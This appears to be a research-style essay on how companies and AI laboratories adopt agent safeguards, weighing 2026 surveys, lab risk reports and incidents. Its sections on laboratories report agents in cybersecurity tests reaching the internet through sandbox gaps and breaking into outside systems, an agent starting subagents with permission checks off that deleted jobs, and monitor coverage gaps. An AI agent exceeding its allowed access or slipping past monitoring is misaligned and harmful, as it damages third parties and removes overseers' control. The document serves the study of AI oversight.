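Surveys cover many more companies than the news does, and one also suggests a shift towards human approval. In July 2026, VentureBeat asked companies with autonomous agents whether they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were building towards this within a year. 75% said yes. In August, the figure was 56%, according to Plumb.

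The August figure combines the 32% that already allowed such changes for certain low-risk agents and the 24% that were working towards allowing them. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The two surveys had different, self-selected respondents. In August, 53% of respondents made the final decision on AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. The share among these decision-makers fell even more, from 88% to 61%, so their larger presence in August does not explain the overall fall. But the samples could differ in ways VentureBeat did not measure. About 118 of the 140 August respondents had autonomous agents, so even with random sampling, the August figure of 56% would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

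Bad experiences could have caused the change. Of the companies that test agents before release, 61% had at least one agent or AI feature pass its tests and then cause a failure that affected customers in the past year. But Plumb's article does not compare these companies with the rest, and VentureBeat says its data do not establish the cause. VentureBeat could check whether the companies that had such failures were also the ones that kept human review. The Binance theft cannot explain the change, because it happened two months later.

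Spending priorities did not shift in the same way. In August, 30% expected human review to be the reliability investment that would grow most over the next year, more than chose any other option, but 31% had already chosen it in July. One possible reason is that a company that decides not to automate its approvals can keep its existing reviewers.

In VentureBeat's separate security surveys, reported isolation fell from 30% in June to 18% in the later wave. The increase in planned human review is fairly good evidence of growing caution among VentureBeat's readers. It is weak evidence on whether they chose review instead of isolation, because the security and reliability surveys asked different people different questions, and nobody has followed the same companies over time.

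### What agencies, standards and insurers ask for

Companies could also add isolation because an outside body recommends it. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA and its partner agencies published in May 2026, recommends isolation along with the other main safeguards. But the guidance is only advisory, so a company can follow just the parts that suit its existing systems. The UK and US agencies behind it have given similar advice on network segmentation for years, and segmentation is still uncommon.

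NIST's work on agents covers both access control and isolation, but its cybersecurity centre proposed a project in February 2026 specifically on identity and authorization for agents. Most of the pressure for isolation has come from companies and researchers who answered NIST's request for comments. Standardizing identity and authorization first makes sense because an agent's credentials have to work with other companies' services, while a sandbox can work without anyone else's agreement. But a company that follows the new standards as they appear may get detailed help with access and records well before it gets any with isolation.

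Insurers could encourage isolation by charging more for agents that are not isolated, but some have moved to avoid the risk instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in liability policies. An exclusion leaves the insured company with more of the loss, which gives it a reason to buy safeguards, but does not require or recommend specific ones, such as isolation, access control or records.

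Even an insurer that covers agents might not insist on isolation. Suppose an insurer in the earlier worked example pays the company's entire 60% share of the loss. With scoping in place, isolation would reduce the insurer's payments by $252,000 a year but cost the company $350,000. The insurer could not offer a large enough discount to cover that cost without losing money. The company faced the same problem without insurance, because neither pays for the harm to outsiders.

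That would change if courts made companies pay for more of this harm, or if isolation became cheaper. An insurer with thousands of customers could also use their claims to estimate how much loss isolation prevents, which a single company can hardly do. But the insurer would have to inspect the sandboxes, because if it only asked customers whether they had one, a customer whose container can access the whole disk would get the same discount as one using a secure virtual machine.

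## AI laboratories: what the pattern predicts and what the record shows

AI developers also run agents inside their own companies, to write code, carry out experiments and test new models. The safeguards on these agents, sometimes called lab-level control measures, allow a further test of the explanations for the gap between scoping and isolation. If laboratories choose safeguards the way other companies do, the evidence so far suggests five predictions:

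| Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Laboratories first adopt measures that reuse company security, such as accounts, access limits and logs | They build special protections for agents before applying their ordinary ones |
| Review after the fact comes before blocking in real time | They block dangerous actions before they start reviewing records |
| Isolation that slows research comes late and with exceptions | They isolate all their agents from the start |
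| Adoption jumps when developers build a measure into shared tools, or after an incident | Coverage is the same for every tool, and incidents change little |
| Commitments that cost release time weaken under competition | Laboratories keep such commitments while rivals move ahead |

These predictions came after the events that test them, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have described their internal safeguards in some detail.

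### Ordinary company security

In a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) relied partly on its ordinary security measures, which it believed made it difficult to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to plant hidden weaknesses in its software. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, described a programme for protecting weights that broadly follows SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two security standards that many other companies use. The Frontier Model Forum also considers established standards relevant to the infrastructure that agents run on.

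These documents show that laboratories reuse company security, but not that they adopted it first. Any company has accounts and passwords before it has agents, so the first prediction is almost certain to hold if these count as company security. Checking when laboratories limited each person or agent to the access they needed would be a harder test.

Strict scoping seems to have taken a special effort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April 2026, partly because the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring. The drive reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. OpenAI was still reducing standing privileges in its research environment in August. Strict scoping thus came late at both laboratories, as at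 other companies. But neither has published when it introduced each safeguard, so public records can't be used to test the order in the first prediction.

### Review before blocking

The order is clearer for monitoring. In the period the 2025 report covers, an AI supervisor checked 10% of the code edits and shell commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of Anthropic's employees. A researcher then looked at the most suspicious actions, roughly ten out of every 50,000 a week. Both checks happened after the agent had acted.

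Claude Code already had one real-time safeguard, since it asked users to approve unusual shell commands before running them. But Anthropic reported that most users automatically approved code changes and the execution of some code, which weakened this safeguard. The report suggested monitoring most internal use with a classifier, an AI system that sorts actions as acceptable or suspicious. Anthropic thought the risk might fall more than tenfold if the classifier could also stop an agent.

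In April 2026, Anthropic still relied mainly on after-the-fact review. Its researchers read about 50 agent runs a week, and the company acknowledged that its blocking measures were not aimed at the risks discussed in its report. Its February risk report had a similar emphasis. Five of the nine headings in the appendix on safeguards concern monitoring, and none mentions isolation or permissions. By the end of August, after incidents in its cybersecurity tests, the company had built a classifier that can block an agent's action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

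False alarms are one reason to start with after-the-fact review rather than blocking. In April, the more thorough of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it checked. If it had blocked everything it flagged, and false alarms were independent, about a third of harmless tasks involving 40 checks would have been interrupted at least once. With after-the-fact review, a second automated stage could discard 95% of the flags before anyone had to read them, and no agent had to wait.

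OpenAI has moved towards real-time intervention but has not fully reached it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour before it is paused. That is a fast response for a security team, but it is slow relative to how quickly an agent works. Automatic shutdown for severe cases is still a goal.

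The record supports the second prediction, but that prediction covers only judgments about individual actions. Network rules that block all outside connections also work in real time, and laboratories had them well before August.

### The boundaries that failed in the 2026 tests

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted on real outside systems. The affected companies included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

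| Organization | Boundary that was missing or too wide | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sandboxes could reach an internal software-package server that had internet access; existing monitors did not cover these tests | Stronger sandboxes and network limits; compulsory monitoring of tests with tools for its more capable models |
| Anthropic | A misconfiguration left a partner's test environment connected to the internet, with few other barriers | Checks that sandboxes are sealed; real-time blocking; stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
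| AISI | Internet access was deliberately open; nobody had built monitoring to watch these tests as they ran | Finer network controls; a justification for each grant of internet access; real-time monitoring |

The details come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

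All three organizations used sandboxes, so a survey would have counted them as isolating their agents. AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from its other systems, as intended, but the agents could still reach the internet, where they took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Meta in August, when a misconfigured sandbox let one of the company's models reach the internet and compromise another company's systems.

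Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six of the runs. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed them. A random review of 0.2% of the runs would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six. AISI's rate of 8% is far higher, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differed and AISI had given every agent internet access.

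### Isolation came early, but with exceptions

Half of the third prediction is wrong, because the laboratories did not wait for an attack to start isolating training and testing. Anthropic had typically run its training and testing in sandboxes separate from its production systems, and OpenAI also used sandboxes for both before its incident.

This makes sense if isolating experiments takes laboratories little extra effort. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for success. Each attempt needs a clean environment, or files from one attempt could spoil the next. A laboratory therefore has to build something like a sandbox even if it isn't thinking about security, while a retailer running a support agent has no such need. DeepSeek's container platform exists mainly for this kind of training.

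The exceptions appeared where isolation interfered with the work. OpenAI gave its agents' sandboxes access to the package server because the agents had to install software packages. AISI left internet access open so that agents could download tools and researchers could see what the models could do. In both cases, agents then used this access for something else.

Employees' everyday agents are another exception. Citing a February 2026 Anthropic document, Charnock and colleagues report that the company's internal agents ran with various combinations of sandboxes and lists of permitted websites, but only some had a sandbox. By August, according to Anthropic, the most autonomous kinds of internal use had either a sandbox or the AI reviewer from auto mode. Anthropic presumably allows either measure because some work does not fit in a sandbox.

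OpenAI said its new security standards, which required stricter isolation, had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, many training and testing jobs for its upcoming model Astra were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure environments. This fits the earlier measurements, which suggested that a well-prepared sandbox runs quickly but takes a lot of effort to fit to existing work. OpenAI has not published how many engineer-hours the move took, a figure that would help other companies plan the same change.

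So the prediction that isolation comes late is contradicted for experiments. The prediction that it comes with exceptions is supported.

### Coverage follows the shared tools

Anthropic monitors its employees' use of the most common agent tools much more closely than other internal traffic. In April 2026, its more thorough monitor sampled 25% of the relevant exchanges from those tools, but only 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use. A second, simpler monitor checked all of the common tools' output that included the model's reasoning, but only 5% of such output from the other traffic.

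Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that experimental agents often had more access and less monitoring than standard tools. It proposed monitoring that a developer could add with a trivial code change, perhaps through the software libraries employees already used to call models. It estimated that this could reduce the risks described in the report by up to half.

According to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm it because no monitoring record exists. The company learned of the agents from the damage and has since added blocking controls.

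A company can apply a safeguard carefully to its main product and still leave it off elsewhere. Bioweapon filters, like monitoring, had a gap in coverage. For eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without these filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

OpenAI's figures show why a single coverage percentage can mislead. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. After the incident, it concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

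Both companies have since responded with broader rules. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a sufficiently capable model uses tools in training or tests. Anthropic is building controls into the internal service employees use to run its models, to prevent them from accidentally starting agents with weaker protections. Like a default that a web host switches on for all its customers, these controls do not rely on each researcher to remember the safeguard.

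The evidence, mainly the difference in coverage within Anthropic, supports the part of the fourth prediction about shared tools. A comparison of coverage before and after the company added monitoring to a particular library would be useful, but Anthropic has not published one.

### Small warnings and large incidents

The incidents in the summer of 2026 led to major changes within weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. AISI stopped the affected tests within about an hour of the alert and then changed its rules on internet access.

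Earlier warnings had led to much smaller changes, and OpenAI made a thorough change only after another company was harmed. In late May, an OpenAI team saw that an agent had internet access it should not have had, but the people responsible for the July response did not know how significant this was. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package server and resumed testing. The agents regained internet access the day the rebuild was finished. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

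Job deletions at Anthropic followed a similar pattern. Anthropic's April update described two cases in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many jobs on a cluster. An automated monitor flagged both, but a later review stage did not pass them on, probably because it focused on more dangerous behaviour. The unmonitored deletion in the August report was therefore at least the third such case.

An incident at a competitor can also prompt a lab to act. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own test records and stopped its cybersecurity tests. None of the affected organizations had complained to Anthropic, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these cases might have stayed hidden for months.

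The best counterexample is Anthropic's April security drive, which began before the company knew of any of these incidents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It did this because Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and because its internal use of agents was growing quickly. So labs do not always need an incident before they adopt safeguards. But Anthropic overlooked tests in partners' environments during the drive and gave them more attention only after the July review.

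Adoption jumped after incidents, which supports this part of the fourth prediction. All three laboratories strengthened both isolation and monitoring, whereas Amazon mainly added human review. The laboratories probably responded this way because agents had acted through network connections that stronger isolation could have blocked.

### Commitments to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections.

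This argument has some force, because a pause by one laboratory does not stop its competitors and may let them catch up or take the lead. But a laboratory can make the same argument whenever a pause would hurt it, which is when a prior commitment matters most.

Anthropic still paused some of its work that summer, though no commitment required it to. In February it had given up its promise to pause but kept the option, which makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account. In August, it distinguished a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from a slowdown across the whole field, which it said would require coordination between governments and industry. It called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate such a slowdown as soon as possible.

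OpenAI's record points the other way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, even if the company does not plan to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. Without waiting for proof, it slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

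Neither pause was a strong test of competitive pressure. OpenAI had just had a serious incident, so it had reasons to tighten security regardless of what its framework required. Anthropic was pausing some training at about the same time, so each company stood to lose less to the other. The delay to Astra probably lasted only weeks, since Charnock and colleagues cited its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, in September. A stronger test would be a pause of several months while a rival released a better model.

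The record therefore supports the fifth prediction at Anthropic, which gave competition as a reason, but so far contradicts it at OpenAI. Two cases are too few to show which is more typical.

### The scores

| Prediction | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Company security comes first | Untestable | Laboratories reuse it, but have not published when each measure began |
| Review comes before blocking | Supported | Anthropic reviewed samples in 2025 and added real-time blocking to its tests in 2026 |
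| Isolation comes late | Contradicted for experiments | Training and tests already ran in sandboxes before the incidents |
| Isolation has exceptions | Supported | Package server at OpenAI; open internet at AISI; only some of Anthropic's internal agents sandboxed |
| Shared tools raise adoption | Supported | Anthropic's thorough monitor sampled common tools 125 times as often as other traffic |
| Incidents raise adoption | Supported | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all tightened their boundaries within weeks |
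| Commitments weaken under competition | Supported at Anthropic, contradicted at OpenAI | Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge; OpenAI applied its rule to Astra |

The predictions that the record supports would also fit a simpler explanation, in which laboratories tackle the problems they know about and learn of others when something goes wrong. But that doesn't explain why laboratories isolated agents early in experiments but only partly in employees' everyday work. How much effort it takes to fit isolation to the work explains both.

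### Are laboratories comparable to other companies?

Laboratories have advantages over most companies. They write their own agent software, so they can change a default without waiting for a supplier. They also employ security specialists and people who study how agents misbehave. When an outside tester found that Anthropic's monitoring missed subagents (agents started by another agent), the company fixed the bug in less than a day. An ordinary customer would have had to report the bug and rely on the supplier to fix it.

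AI laboratories have also spent more on safeguards than most companies could justify. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Anthropic says its engineers have put more effort into containing agents than into supervising what they do, at least in its products. VentureBeat's surveys found the opposite priorities. Laboratories also have a reputation to protect, because a company that sells AI agents looks bad when its own agents break into someone else's servers.

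But there are reasons to expect laboratories to do worse. Researchers often need broad access, and they try new agents before anyone has added the usual safeguards. In 2025, some Anthropic users who automatically approved changes had elevated permissions that normally require two people's consent. Laboratories also switch off protections on purpose when they test for dangerous abilities, because a filter would hide what the model can do.

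As a result, a laboratory's customers can be better protected than its own tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's software and instructions in these tests could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. The company had built effective safeguards but had not applied them to these tests.

More of the harm from a laboratory's agents may also fall on others, which gives the laboratory less reason to adopt safeguards. The agents in the 2026 tests broke into other organizations' systems and targeted people unconnected to the tests. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products' availability, although agents also compromised part of its research infrastructure. The investigations and paused research that followed harmed the laboratories much more than the incidents themselves, but they happened largely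 because the laboratories discovered and disclosed what the agents had done.

Laboratories also have more to lose from any delay a safeguard causes, because they compete on speed. A retailer whose support agent is delayed a week by a sandbox loses a week of savings, but a laboratory whose largest training run is delayed may see a competitor release a better model first. That could make a laboratory reluctant to use isolation even when it has the engineers it needs.

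On balance, laboratories seem better than other companies at building safeguards and responding to serious incidents, but not clearly better at applying safeguards everywhere. The comparison with other companies is therefore more useful for predicting where gaps will appear, such as in new tools, partners' systems and work that needs an exception, than for predicting how much a laboratory will do once it takes a gap seriously.

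### What outsiders could check

Much of this record consists of what laboratories chose to publish. One alternative is an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. METR found that the monitoring did not cover traffic from tools other than Claude Code. It had also begun a broader assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

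In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the main model or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records. Because there was so much material, they used AI agents for a substantial part of the analysis, which cost about $400,000. A later agreement between METR and Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information.

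These assessments have concentrated on monitoring and on how agents behaved. Charnock and colleagues know of no trial that has examined security controls and permissions, including isolation. They suggest that evaluators could:

- read the rules for deciding which agents need a sandbox, and check whether staff follow them
- test whether an agent can get out of a sandbox or reach other internal networks
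- compare what each agent can access with what its task requires
- review who approved each increase in an agent's permissions, and why

The first and last of these would help most with the predictions that remain uncertain. Dated permission records could show whether access limits came first and whether they loosened over time, as they did at Binance. A list of agents without sandboxes, with the reason for each exception, would show whether cost, habit or unclear ownership explains the gaps. Researchers could also use these records to test explanations that company surveys cannot separate.

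Laboratories may be reluctant to allow this, because a description of a sandbox's weak points would help an attacker. Evaluators could use the company's own computers and leave sensitive details out of their public reports. But a laboratory could also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. In the investigation at OpenAI, the company could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed reports at least quarterly, and a right to redact only what is truly sensitive.

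The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement. These commitments are voluntary, and keeping them takes staff time and could delay research, so the fifth prediction applies to them too.

Laws could make some information available even if companies don't volunteer it. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires developers to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Illinois' SB 315, from 2026, would reveal more about compliance, because large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they meet the law's requirements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent evaluators to test models. These tests can show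 how a model behaves, but not necessarily what its developer's own agents are allowed to access.

None of these provisions specifically calls for the share of internal agents that run in a sandbox, the share of their activity that a monitor covers, or the number of exceptions. A laboratory could publish all three figures without describing how its defences work. The figures would need common definitions, because a sandbox with an open internet connection should not count the same as a sealed one.
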